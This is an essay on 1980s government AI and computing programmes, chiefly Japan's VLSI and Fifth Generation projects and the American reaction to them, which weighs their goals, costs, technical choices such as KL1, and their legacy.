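# What past state-led AI megaprojects show about governments' ability to steer AI

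## What governments set out to do, and how to judge it

Between 1982 and 1985, Japan, the United States, Britain, the European Community and the Soviet Union each started a large public programme for artificial intelligence (AI) and advanced computing. Japan went first, and the Western governments followed largely because they feared Japanese firms would take market share in computing, as they already had in cars and memory chips.

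Together, these programmes are the closest thing on record to a test of whether a state can steer AI research. Steering means changing what a field works on or achieves, not just paying for more of it. The question has returned since 2024, as people talk of an AI race against China and governments buy computing power for AI and test the most capable models.

| Country or bloc | Programme | Dates | Sponsor |
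|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Fifth Generation project (FGCS) | From 1982, on a ten-year plan | Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) |
| United States | Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | DARPA, the defence research agency |
| United States | Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | From 1983 | Member firms |
| Britain | Alvey Programme | From 1983, on a five-year plan | Department of Trade and Industry, with the defence ministry and the science research council |
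| European Community | ESPRIT | From 1984, on a ten-year plan | European Commission |
| Soviet Union | START | From 1985, on a three-year plan | State Committee for Science and Technology, with the Academy of Sciences |

Unlike the other projects, MCC was funded by private companies. It belongs with them because American firms founded it in response to the same Japanese plan and used the same method of sharing research among rivals.

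### What AI meant around 1980

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised the US Congress, described the state of AI research in 1985 in *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*. Researchers wanted machines that could act in complicated surroundings, converse in ordinary language, show common sense and learn from experience. After about 25 years of research nobody had built such a machine, but companies could buy three much narrower kinds of product: programs that answered database queries typed in English, vision systems for robots, and expert systems.

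An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules taken from specialists to a narrow problem. To build one, a programmer might interview a pump engineer and turn the answers into rules such as "if the motor runs and no water comes out, suspect the inlet valve". A separate part of the program matches the rules to the facts of a case and chains them together until it reaches a conclusion. The program cannot find a fault that the engineer never mentioned.

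Logic programming means writing a program as logical statements from which the computer derives answers. The best-known logic programming language is Prolog. A programmer might state that Anna is Ben's parent, that Ben is Carla's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If asked for Carla's grandparent, the computer combines the three statements and finds Anna. The programmer supplies the facts and rules and leaves most of the procedure to the computer. Expert systems are an obvious use for logic programming because their rules are already close to logical statements.

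Both techniques search through possible chains of rules, and the search grows fast. If three rules could apply at every step, a chain of ten steps would have 3^10 possible paths, about 59,000, and a chain of twenty would have about 3.5 billion. Nearly all computers of the time carried out instructions one at a time, and OTA's analysts thought this design was nearing its physical speed limit. This led to interest in parallel computers, which work on a problem with many processors at once, because different processors could follow different paths through the rules.

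In the example above, a thousand processors working with no waste would let the machine search chains only about six steps longer in the same time. OTA's analysts made a similar point about the history of the field. Optimism about electronic brains had repeatedly faded because the basic methods became "impossibly slow" as researchers gave their systems more information and more realistic situations. Faster hardware could ease that limit somewhat, but researchers still had to find better methods.

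The hope for cheap chips was better supported. Around 1984, the computer scientist Brian Gaines calculated that the world's chip makers were producing some 25 chips a year for every person alive. He argued in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that only consumers could absorb that many in the long run, and that ordinary people would buy computers in large numbers only if they could use them without technical skill. Such computers would have to handle speech, writing and knowledge. On this reasoning, cheap chips would make AI practical and AI would create the market for the chips.

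### The chip project that others took as a model

Officials also needed a reason to think that a ministry could organise this kind of research. They found one in Japan's very large scale integration (VLSI) project of 1976 to 1980. VLSI means putting very many transistors on one chip.

MITI had sponsored computer projects aimed at IBM before the VLSI project. In December 1966 it began a five-year, 10-billion-yen effort to outperform the IBM System/360, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project* (2023). In 1975, rumours reached Japan that IBM would soon bring out a "future system" built on VLSI chips, and the VLSI project grew out of them. Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, credits politicians of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party with the idea of a joint laboratory, and reports that the computer makers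 opposed it and that MITI itself was sceptical. The US National Research Council's *"Hybrid" Organizations*, from the late 1980s, instead traces the idea to MITI officials and the leaders of its electronics laboratory. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba joined the laboratory, partly because the subsidy depended on it.

Sakakibara put the cost at about 70 billion yen ($288 million) over four years, including 30 billion yen in interest-free government loans. Japan's present economy ministry, METI, gives similar figures of 73 billion and 29 billion yen. *"Hybrid" Organizations* puts the government share at 60 percent, but both pairs of figures imply about two-fifths, which is the better estimate. The total was large for the Japanese firms but ordinary by American standards; the head of Texas Instruments remarked that his company spent as much by itself.

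About 100 researchers, most of them on loan from the five rivals, worked in the joint laboratory. They kept to "common and basic" technology, chiefly ways of drawing very fine patterns on silicon, while the firms developed devices in their own laboratories. Rival firms can share this kind of work, called pre-competitive research, because it stops short of products they would sell against each other. The firms argued for half a year over where to put the laboratory and for about a year over its research themes. The project's managing director, a retired MITI official, wrote in a Tokyo magazine in 1980 that he had gone drinking with the researchers as often as he could during the four years to get them to talk to one another.

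By 1980 the project had produced more than a thousand patent applications and three kinds of machine for drawing circuits with electron beams. METI points to the rise in Japan's share of the world semiconductor market, from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988.

Two decades later, Sigurdson (2004), in *VLSI Revisited*, found a consensus that the project had been an exceptional success, but some company insiders disagreed. Some of them said that only the equipment makers had benefited, and that the firms went along because nobody refuses money. The planners' central technical expectation, that chip makers would need electron beams in the 1980s, was also wrong. Engineers kept improving the older method, which projects the circuit pattern with light, and the industry stayed with it. It is also unclear how much the famous laboratory mattered. Sakakibara thought it was the most important cause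 of success, and its staff filed about half of the patent applications. But according to *"Hybrid" Organizations*, the firms did most of the research on their own premises.

Foreign governments began promoting research consortia before these doubts were settled. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, write that Europe and North America did so less because of economic theory than because Japan seemed to have used consortia "to great effect". (This is Mariko Sakakibara, not the Kiyonori Sakakibara who studied the VLSI project.) An article from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes other countries for copying a Japanese practice they knew little about, and says the Japanese government spent strikingly little on promoting technology.

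Japan also copied the VLSI project. Kiyonori Sakakibara lists the Fifth Generation project among those organised on the same principle, but says it was supposed to produce original research, whereas the VLSI researchers were catching up. They knew what IBM was expected to build and roughly when, and they had existing ideas to test.

The later history of Japanese chip research suggests that this difference matters. *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura 2009) describes a string of consortia that the country set up from the mid-1990s in imitation of the VLSI project. One yielded 246 patent applications but won little appreciation. Two others worked in the same building and ended up doing nearly the same research, because their staff learned of each other's results only at open seminars and society meetings. Fujimura's explanation is that the VLSI project had a simpler task. In the 1970s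 the fineness of a chip's pattern depended almost entirely on one type of equipment, so the project's members could concentrate on that. By the 2000s materials, machines and transistor designs all depended on one another. A plan for thinking computers, with new chips, new languages and new applications, looks much more like the chip research of the 2000s than that of the 1970s.

### Four things a state may try to do

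The easiest thing for a government to do is supply money. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) recounts how DARPA, starting in 1962, turned American AI from a handful of small projects into a large field. For the first 10 to 15 years, the leading researchers could use that money with almost no regard for immediate applications. One project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget to AI, with few specific objectives. Money alone can therefore build a field while leaving researchers to decide what to study.

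A government may also choose a technical direction, as the VLSI planners did with electron beams. DARPA later set a broader direction when it moved its AI support towards applied work for the military. Choosing a direction concentrates effort, which helps if the choice is good, but a bad choice also keeps people from the work they would otherwise have done. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate who ran research at Bell Laboratories, warned in 1983 that a crash effort in one area would pull talented people out of others.

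Getting parts built on schedule and combined into one system takes yet another skill. If one team is designing a processor, another a programming language for it and a third an application in that language, a delay or change of plan in any team disrupts the other two teams' work. The VLSI project provides little evidence about whether a ministry can manage this, since its members could mostly work on improving one class of equipment and then use the results in their own companies.

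A project's results also have to be used. The American government had a strong record on this in computing because it was the customer. The army took delivery of ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, in 1945, and the codebreakers and nuclear weapons laboratories ordered many of the fast machines that followed. OTA's analysts concluded that government demand had been the main force behind each generation of advanced scientific computers. They also saw that the government's influence was shrinking as commercial sales grew. A state has even less influence over consumer products, since households decide what to buy.

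### The yardsticks

The obvious way to judge a programme is against its own stated goals. This is fair to the people who ran it, who shouldn't be held to aims they never had, but programmes with modest or vague goals pass more easily. It also matters who does the judging. For example, the claim that the VLSI project had caught up with IBM came from the manager of the project's laboratory.

Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the public money. It is the hardest test to apply because nobody can observe the same country over the same years without the programme. For example, Sigurdson attributes Japan's rising share of the chip market partly to tight quality control and to parent companies rich enough to keep investing. OTA's *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development* casts doubt on attributing market success to research alone, since production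 and marketing also matter.

The better evidence comes from comparing firms. Branstetter and Sakakibara found that Japanese companies that often joined government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of it, even after allowing for the possibility that productive firms join more often. This is an average over many consortia, so it doesn't show whether any one project worked. Their 2002 follow-up, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, found that consortia did better where members had more to learn from one another and, with weaker evidence, where they competed less in the same products. The VLSI firms were fierce competitors, so on the second count their project was not promising.

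A project that fails to meet its goal can still leave behind lasting skills and tools. Every researcher on the VLSI project returned to their company afterwards, and Japanese chip makers came to rely less on foreign production equipment. Imports fell from 70 or 80 percent of the domestic market in the project's first years to about half in 1980. In AI, the standard example is LISP, a programming language from the late 1950s. It required automatic memory management, and this influenced widely used languages such as Java.

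The remaining test is whether the field later went in the direction the government chose. This test relies on hindsight, so it can be unfair to a sensible bet that lost. The result can also depend on when the project is judged, because an approach that looks dead after ten years may revive after thirty.

A programme can succeed by some measures and fail by others, as an invented case shows. A government pays three firms 100 million crowns over five years for a special parallel computer that can read nine in ten handwritten postal addresses. The firms deliver it on time, and it meets the target. However, two of them had already budgeted 60 million crowns of their own for the same work, and they withdraw that money when the grant arrives. Most of the grant therefore replaces money the firms would have spent anyway, and the programme adds only 40 million crowns of research. Some two hundred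 engineers learn pattern recognition on the project, and most of them still work in the field a decade later. The post office scraps the machine after eighteen months, because by then an ordinary office computer can do the job at a twentieth of the price.

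## Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project

The Fifth Generation project was Japan's attempt to build parallel computers that could reason with stored knowledge. MITI paid for it from 1982, and the newly created Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo ran it. ICOT's researchers delivered most of the machines and software they had promised, roughly on time. But by then the computer industry had moved to general-purpose machines and had little use for the results.

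### How the plan arose

In the mid-1970s MITI asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body that promoted computing, to investigate a computer that would break with existing designs. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, relays accounts of what followed from a JIPDEC director and from Koichi Furukawa, a former deputy director of ICOT's research centre. Starting in 1979, a committee of about a hundred people from universities, government laboratories and industry met well over a hundred times. They considered machines for logical inference, systems for very large databases, fast workstations, computers with distributed functions, and supercomputers for science. By the end of 1980 they had chosen inference over the other options, including fast workstations, which later became the main competition for ICOT's machines.

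The first four generations of computers differed in their parts: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then VLSI chips. The fifth would work differently, using many processors to draw conclusions from stored knowledge. Furukawa also recalls a policy motive. Japanese computers had caught up with foreign ones, and officials were discussing whether national projects should now take on the risks of original science.

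JIPDEC presented the plan at a conference in Tokyo from 19 to 22 October 1981, where the minister for trade and industry gave an address. JIPDEC (1982) published the programme the following March, and its list of speakers shows that the technical ideas came from MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory. Researchers from the laboratory gave all four talks on the research plan for knowledge processing, and their colleague Kazuhiro Fuchi gave the overview. Fuchi became director of ICOT's research centre, and Furukawa and Shunichi Uchida, who had also spoken for the laboratory, held senior posts under him.

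Some guests on the closing panel had doubts. Jacques-Louis Lions, the president of the French computing institute INRIA, thought the planners had not consulted users enough. I. Toda, who ran a research division at Japan's public telephone corporation, said from experience that it was extremely difficult to design a general-purpose machine from the outset in an area where engineers had little earlier work to draw on. P. J. Riganati of the US National Bureau of Standards suggested that the planners publish a list of what the project was not.

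### Why Fuchi's group chose logic programming

According to JIPDEC's summary of the plan, existing computers handled speech, pictures and ordinary language badly because engineers had designed them for arithmetic. Programmers had also written so much software for these designs that manufacturers could hardly change them. The committee wanted a computer that people could talk to, and that could draw conclusions from stored specialist knowledge and write programs from a description of what the user needed.

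Logic programming seemed to fit all of these purposes. "Ben is Carla's parent" can be an entry in a database or a fact in an expert system. A rule of grammar, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", is also a logical statement. Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, defended the choice in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, an essay from the time of the project. He argued that logic programming could make a major contribution to databases and software specification as well as to AI. Fuchi (1987), in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, called it extremely well suited to processing human language.

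Logic programming was also attractive because it suited parallel processing. A logic program leaves the order of the work open, so processors can divide the rules among themselves, and two processors can sometimes check two conditions of a single rule at the same time. Furukawa writes in Kahaner that the project had two targets, knowledge processing and parallel processing, and adopted logic programming as the key to both.

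The plan put a logic language between the hardware and the software. One group would build machines to run the language fast, and another would write all the software in it. The whole project therefore depended on one young style of programming. Furukawa says that nobody had done systematic research based on Prolog before.

Fuchi seems to have settled on logic early. Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, met him at an AI conference in Tokyo in August 1979, more than a year before the committee settled its objectives. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) recalls finding that they shared a vision of logic as a single approach to building and using computers. A hundred people spent two years on alternatives, so the committee did more than confirm Fuchi's view. But the researchers who presented logic programming in 1981 already believed in it, and MITI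 then put them in charge.

### Money, people and dates

MITI negotiated the budget with the Ministry of Finance every year, but the tasks followed a plan that the committee had drawn up before ICOT existed. Kahaner gives these approximate figures:

| Stage | Fiscal years | Task | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–1984 | Basic technologies | ¥8 billion |
| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | Small and medium subsystems | ¥22 billion |
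| Final | 1989–1991 | Complete prototype | ¥21 billion |
| One-year extension | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | ¥3.6 billion |

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's total cost at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million). The government had lent about ¥30 billion to the VLSI project over four years, so the Fifth Generation project cost nearly twice as much public money in total but only about two-thirds as much per year. The more important difference is that computer makers paid more than half the cost of the VLSI project, whereas MITI covered the whole Fifth Generation research budget, even though the companies helped to found ICOT.

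Sources date the end of the project to 1992, 1993 or 1995. The original ten years ended in March 1992, and ICOT presented its results that June. MITI had already added a year for evaluation, so the main project closed in March 1993, and *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda, 2018) gives that year. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) dates completion to March 1995 because a follow-on project ran for two more fiscal years. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* counts eleven years but gives 1992 as the end, presumably because the last budget year was fiscal 1992, which ran from April 1992 to March 1993.

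ICOT began with about 40 researchers and had about 200 by 1992, including some foreign visitors (Michard, 1992). Most were young engineers on loan from the computer makers. *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, by Haridi and Sundström of the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, says a typical loan lasted about four years. It points out that ICOT had two conflicting aims, because good science needs experienced people to stay, while companies benefit when those people return with what they have learned. ICOT compromised by keeping most of the key researchers and letting some of the others return to their companies when their loans ended.

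Staff loans also suited Japan's labour market, where engineers seldom changed employers. In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997) consider a temporary institute with borrowed staff an effective answer to this low mobility. They think pooling different firms' skills, a usual argument for research consortia, may have mattered less at ICOT than in the VLSI project.

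### From PSI to PIM

ICOT's researchers needed a computer for writing logic programs, so they built the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI). It was a single-processor workstation designed for ESP, an extended version of Prolog, and they wrote its whole operating system in ESP. Designing a workstation around one language was normal at the time. American companies were selling similar machines for LISP, the language most American AI researchers used.

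In the intermediate stage, ICOT connected PSI processors into a parallel computer, the Multi-PSI. The processors already existed, so the engineers only had to develop a new network controller, according to ICOT's guide *Multi-PSI*. Programmers could then practise on a parallel machine while other engineers designed the final one.

The final machine, the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM), came in five models so that ICOT could compare designs. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* describes the largest, PIM/p, which had up to 512 processors in 64 clusters of eight. The processors in each cluster shared a memory, and a network connected the clusters. Two other models had up to 256 processors each, and the last two had 16. The hardware shrank during the project, from more than ten circuit boards for the first PSI's processor to one for a PIM processor.

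Haridi and Sundström doubted that these designs suited the language they had to run. They objected most to the lack of a global address space, a single numbering of all the memory that lets any processor look up any item. Without it, somebody has to decide in advance where each piece of data goes. This is hard in AI programs because nobody can predict which branch of a search will be long, so some processors end up idle while others have too much to do.

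They rated the work inside the clusters more highly. Each processor stored copies of recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory, and the hardware kept the copies consistent. Successful commercial parallel computers were starting to work the same way, so the engineers learned something their employers could use.

### What KL1 gave up

Prolog was hard to run on many processors at once. When a Prolog program has a choice, it tries one option, and if that fails it goes back and tries the next, which is called backtracking. Suppose a database lists Carla's parents, Ben and Dora, and Dora's mother, but neither of Ben's parents. To find a grandparent of Carla's, Prolog tries Ben, fails, goes back and succeeds with Dora. Backtracking is simple with one processor. On a parallel machine, other processors may already be working from the guess about Ben when it fails, and the system has to find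 them and undo their work too.

Several researchers outside Japan were working on logic languages without backtracking. One of them, the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, developed such a language while visiting ICOT. In these languages, each rule begins with a short test called a guard. The program takes the first rule whose guard succeeds and permanently discards the alternatives. Kazunori Ueda designed a simpler language of this type, Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), and ICOT made it the core of KL1, the language for its parallel machines.

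Once a KL1 program commits to one alternative, it never tries the others. Programmers have to write out that search themselves, whereas Prolog does it automatically, which had been one of its main attractions. Körner, Leuschel and colleagues (2022) recount in *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* that the designers called KL1 a "kernel" language because they hoped to add Prolog's search back later, but never did. Körner and colleagues think the loss probably reduced the project's influence.

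Furukawa saw it very differently and called GHC the project's most important achievement. KL1 gave the hardware and software groups a fixed interface, so they could work in parallel. It was also good enough for writing PIMOS, a complete operating system for the PIM. Both points are fair, but much of ICOT's early work on human language was in Prolog or ESP, and Haridi and Sundström write that the project couldn't make effective use of it after the move to KL1. ICOT put a lot of effort into translating Prolog's techniques into KL1 but only partly succeeded.

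ICOT may not have had to make this sacrifice. Research groups in Sweden, Britain and the United States got real speed-ups from parallel systems that still supported full Prolog. Some of these systems ran on machines whose processors all shared one memory, which was probably easier than working with the 64 clusters of PIM/p. Haridi and Sundström's institute also found a way to combine Prolog and GHC, but by then ICOT had too little time left to use it.

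### The targets and what ICOT showed in 1992

ICOT measured speed in logical inferences per second, where one inference is one application of a rule. The usual test program joins two lists and has two rules. If the first list is empty, the answer is the second list. Otherwise, the program removes the first list's first item, joins the rest to the second list, and puts the item back at the front. Joining a list of three items to another list takes four inferences, one for each item and one for the empty list at the end.

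The planners wanted between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second. *Supercomputers* (1983), a January memo by the US Intelligence Community Staff, reproduces this and other Japanese targets from the trade press. It equates one inference with 100 to 1,000 ordinary computer instructions, so the target meant at least 10 billion instructions per second.

| Target from the early 1980s | Position in 1992 |
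|---|---|
| A prototype with about 1,000 processors | Up to 512 in the largest model |
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second | About 250 million when joining lists |
| Translation among several languages with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translators | Techniques and experimental programs for processing language |
| Advice systems with at least 10,000 rules, which users could talk to in ordinary language | Demonstrations, for example in legal reasoning |

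The speed result is weaker than it looks. *What is PIM?*, an ICOT guide from 1992, equates PIM/p's 250 million inferences per second with about 3.6 billion instructions, or some 14 instructions per inference. At the older rate of 100 to 1,000 instructions per inference, the same computing would give only 4 to 36 million inferences per second, well below the target. Part of the gap may be real progress, since the PIM had special instructions that each did more work. But joining lists is about as simple as inference gets, and the planners evidently had heavier steps in mind. The guide's figure also seems to be the speed of one processor multiplied by 512, which leaves out the time real programs lose when processors wait for each other.

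The two application targets, a translator and advice systems, fared worse. By 1987 Fuchi was already describing the project as a source of basic technology for translation systems. In 1993 Furukawa listed parallel programs for chip design, theorem proving, genetics, human language and legal reasoning, but no translator like the one in the plan. As for the advice systems, Haridi and Sundström noted in 1992 that researchers outside ICOT had not yet evaluated its work on knowledge bases.

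Whether ICOT met its goals therefore depends on which goals one counts. Furukawa says that the committee's formal goals were a set of technologies and a prototype with a given speed. ICOT's 1992 statement, *Aim of the Project*, covers the same goals and does not mention translation. Someone who had read the application targets in 1982 would have expected much more. A *New York Times* article of 5 June 1992, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals. Fuchi told the newspaper that people in Japan and abroad were now criticizing the project "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

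### The evaluations by foreign researchers

Two days before that article appeared, ICOT held a closed workshop at a Tokyo hotel to evaluate the project. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) shows that this was not an independent review. Fuchi chaired the workshop and hosted a buffet afterward. The foreign guests had "cooperated and encouraged" the project for years, and ICOT wanted to thank them as well as hear their opinions. Ten of them spoke for ten minutes each.

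Bibel called the project "an outstanding success". He tested some of its major hypotheses and judged all of those sound. He praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing machines and software, and for the large gains from parallel processing. He was open about his long connection with Fuchi and had given an invited lecture at the 1981 conference.

Shapiro was more detached about the workshop, although his own ideas had gone into KL1. Shapiro (1992) described it as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, in which one member of the "Logic Programming Mafia" after another stood up to praise the project and ask for its extension. He then largely agreed with them. In his view, ICOT had reached its technological goals and shown that its approach was practical. But it had not proved that logic programming was better than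 the alternatives, and commercial applications were not well on the way, although he and others had hoped for both in 1982.

Shapiro attributed this partly to lack of time, but mainly to how ICOT chose its applications. Its researchers had written them in what he called an artificial setup, whereas he thought the people who need a program should develop it. Lions had made much the same complaint in 1981, that the planners had not consulted users enough.

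Haridi and Sundström were impressed that ICOT had delivered "nearly all what has been promised" ten years earlier. They also thought it had shown beyond doubt that parallel processing helps with irregular, symbolic problems. Their main criticism was that most of the software ran only on ICOT's own machines, so other researchers could not try it, find its faults and improve it. ICOT sent machines to some foreign laboratories, but they went largely unused. Shapiro reports that all the speakers seemed to agree about this problem, and some called the heavy spending on hardware a mistake.

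There is reason to discount the praise because of who was present, but the criticism also served a purpose, so it is not necessarily more reliable.

Every speaker wanted MITI to keep ICOT open, and the unfinished software was a good argument for that. Shapiro also proposed about 50 grants of some 10 million yen a year for outside research groups such as his own. The complaint about ICOT's custom hardware is still convincing because MITI acted on it. MITI released the software for free in 1992, then spent two more years having it adapted to ordinary computers.

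### Why general-purpose workstations won

When ICOT designed the PSI, specialized machines for AI languages were in fashion everywhere. Haridi and Sundström place the shift to general-purpose hardware at about 1985, as ICOT was starting its intermediate stage.

Rapid progress in chips worked against specialized machines. According to Furukawa in Kahaner, the speed of ICOT's sequential processors quadrupled every three years, or about a hundredfold in ten years. If ordinary processors improved at the same rate, a specialized machine that started out ten times faster would lose its lead in five years unless its makers redesigned it. Makers of ordinary processors could afford frequent redesigns because they spread the cost over far more customers.

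Better software removed much of the remaining need for special machines. David H. D. Warren, a computer scientist who later spoke at ICOT's workshop, had found an efficient way to translate Prolog into simple steps that an ordinary processor could carry out. In 1984 he and others founded a company, Quintus, to sell fast Prolog for the new 32-bit processors. According to Körner and colleagues, Quintus's Prolog quickly became the standard that other Prolog systems followed. Companies could now run Prolog on the same computers they used for other work.

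At the 1981 conference, Toda had given a reason to expect this. He said that new components replace old ones, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, but new functions are added to existing ones. Computers still calculated once they could also store programs and communicate. On this view, inference was likely to become another function of ordinary computers, and the name "fifth generation" was misleading because it suggested a replacement.

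ICOT made the problem worse by building so much from scratch. Under the 1981 plan, new computers were to run existing software as far as possible, but the PSI and the PIM had new operating systems written in new languages. When MITI gave the software away in 1992, anyone who wanted to run the large programs needed one of ICOT's machines. The version for ordinary Unix computers was suitable only for learning the language. The follow-on project included plans for a version ten times faster in September 1993 and one for parallel Unix machines in 1994.

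Haridi and Sundström thought that ICOT could have reacted in 1985 by working out what small additions would help ordinary chips run languages like Prolog. One candidate was support for tags, a few extra bits that mark whether an item is, say, a number or a list. ICOT might then have set an industry standard. Haridi and Sundström blamed ICOT's failure to adapt on its fixed ten-year plan, and recommended paying for each stage only after reviewing the results of the last one and any changes outside the project. ICOT spent most of its last four years building prototypes of things it had already worked out.

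ICOT did change course when its own research ran into trouble, as the move from Prolog to KL1 shows, but it was much less responsive to developments outside the project. MITI had chances to respond at its annual budget talks and at a break between stages that came at about the right time, but the plan already specified what to build in the next stage.

### Was commercial strength an aim?

Nakamura and Shibuya reply to critics who fault the project for its lack of commercial results. They write that making Japanese industry more competitive "was never the goal", and that the government's main purpose was to pay for basic research that would benefit the international community.

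The original plan contradicts the first claim. JIPDEC expected the new computers to help meet international competition, among other things. It said the project would help the Japanese computer industry develop more creative technology and give the country "a means of bargaining power". The translation target included a price, which would be unusual for pure research. Norbert Szyperski, who chaired West Germany's computing research institute, told the 1981 conference that he couldn't believe Japanese companies would wait ten years to bring out challenging products. He thought the project might be "big business" as well as a big venture.

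The second claim has better support. The same plan says that Japan had a duty, as an economic power, to invest in leading research, and MITI invited foreign institutes to take part from the start. In a 1982 report, Shapiro said that the Japanese hoped to refute the accusation that they only exploited other countries' knowledge, and that they planned to share their results internationally. He wrote this ten years before anyone had to explain the lack of products, so these aims were not invented later as an excuse.

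Japan's planners wanted both scientific prestige and a stronger industry, and saw no conflict between them. They promised a prototype by the end of the ten years, so it is unfair to condemn the project because its computers were not on sale in 1992. A fairer criticism is that the participating companies mostly did not want to take the technology further after working on it for a decade.

### What the project left behind

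The project did better as basic research. Haridi and Sundström thought ICOT had influenced other researchers more than they had influenced it, and had contributed to the founding of their own institute. Körner and colleagues credit the project with speeding up work on parallel logic languages around the world, although much of the work on parallel Prolog was done elsewhere. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, adds that the project's committees and conferences collected information from many countries and quickly passed it on to Japanese companies.

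The clearest benefit to Japan was training. Engineers from the computer makers learned to design programming languages, operating systems and parallel machines, and Haridi and Sundström say this would not have been possible without ICOT. The *New York Times* put the number trained at hundreds, perhaps thousands. Hundreds is more plausible for ICOT itself, because with 100 to 200 posts and stays of around four years, a few hundred people could have passed through in eleven years. None of these writers compares the engineers' later careers with those of colleagues who stayed at their companies, so the value of the training is a matter of opinion.

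Nakamura and Shibuya conclude that the project achieved its research aims and that the work it started continued without government money. In a more cautious article with Odagiri a year later, they regard the spread of new knowledge as the project's most important benefit but doubt that the project can serve as a model for others. By then, MITI had started another long computing programme, Real World Computing.

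Most of the research probably would not have happened without government funding. The computer makers put little of their own money into it, and there is no sign that they would have built hundreds of processors for a logic language on their own. In the VLSI project, the companies already wanted the technology, so the subsidy's effect is harder to judge, but they used the results. MITI had far more control over the research at ICOT than in the VLSI project, but much less success in getting anyone to use it.

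## How fear of Japan shaped forecasts, 1981–1984

Several foreign guests at the Tokyo conference of October 1981 doubted the Fifth Generation plan. Yet by the end of 1983 prominent American scientists had warned that Japan would probably succeed and the United States could lose its lead in computing if it didn't respond. ICOT had only opened in April 1982 and had few results, so the scientists based their forecasts mainly on the plan and on Japan's record in other industries.

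### The case for alarm

The best-known warning came from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. They published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World* in 1983, and a computer magazine printed an adaptation, *The fifth generation*, the next year. In the adaptation, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) began by arguing that nations had grown rich from land, labour and capital, but that their future wealth would depend on knowledge. Machines that could reason with knowledge would make professionals many times more productive. They would also help companies design better manufactured goods, so a lead in computing would spread to other industries. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that Japan had a strong reason to try this because it had few natural resources, and that it had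 a national plan, which the United States lacked.

They thought Japan might gain an "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world" by the mid-1990s, and that even partial success would put it far ahead. In the book, they also predicted that knowledge engineering, the craft of building expert systems, would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that America would fall behind without an organised effort of its own.

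Much of the argument depends on a comparison with cars. They wrote that AI in the early 1980s was where the car had been in 1890. The first AI systems already worked, and Japan intended to improve and mass-produce them, as Henry Ford had done with cars. If that was right, the basic inventions existed and the rest was engineering, which Japanese companies did very well.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck had visited ICOT in August 1982 and reported honestly on what they saw. Forty researchers sat at long tables in one room, with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. Some came from companies that expected the project to be an international embarrassment and had sent staff only under pressure from MITI. Feigenbaum and McCorduck gave more weight to the director, Kazuhiro Fuchi. When his hardware committee offered to build a prototype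 in two years, he angrily told them to try for a year and a half. They took this as a sign that he could do what others couldn't, though it could also have suggested that his schedules were unrealistic.

The other prominent warning concerned supercomputers, the fastest machines for numerical work such as weather forecasting and weapons design. Computer scientists from two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, toured Japanese manufacturers in February 1982. In *Japanese supercomputer technology*, published in *Science* that December, Buzbee, Ewald and Worlton (1982) described two Japanese projects: a superspeed computer for scientific calculation and the Fifth Generation project. They wrote that success "appears likely", and that advanced economic and military research in the United States might then depend on access to foreign supercomputers.

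### What American officials had to go on

Officials in Washington were much less sure. On 24 January 1983, five weeks after the *Science* article, a committee on supercomputers met at the request of the White House science office. Two days later, the Intelligence Community Staff reported in a memo to the CIA and two other intelligence agencies that the members' opinions had "differed dramatically" and that they had reached no consensus. The staff member who wrote it saw no strong commitment to government involvement in the next supercomputer or to a concentrated response to the Japanese project.

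The science office gave the members two weeks to answer seven questions. It asked what a successful Japanese "fifth generation and supercomputer" would mean for each agency, how likely the Japanese were to succeed, and what each agency based its opinion on. It also asked whether the federal government should help develop an American equivalent. Some members thought the government should only state what performance it wanted, how many machines it would buy, when, and at roughly what price.

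The last question was the most important, but the 20 charts attached to the memo did little to answer it. The charts bear the name of Los Alamos, the laboratory behind the *Science* article. They largely restate Japan's announced goals, such as how fast the machines should be, and don't show whether anyone knew how to build them. Their sources include the magazine *BYTE*, the trade paper *Computerworld* and two notes from May 1981, five months before the Tokyo conference.

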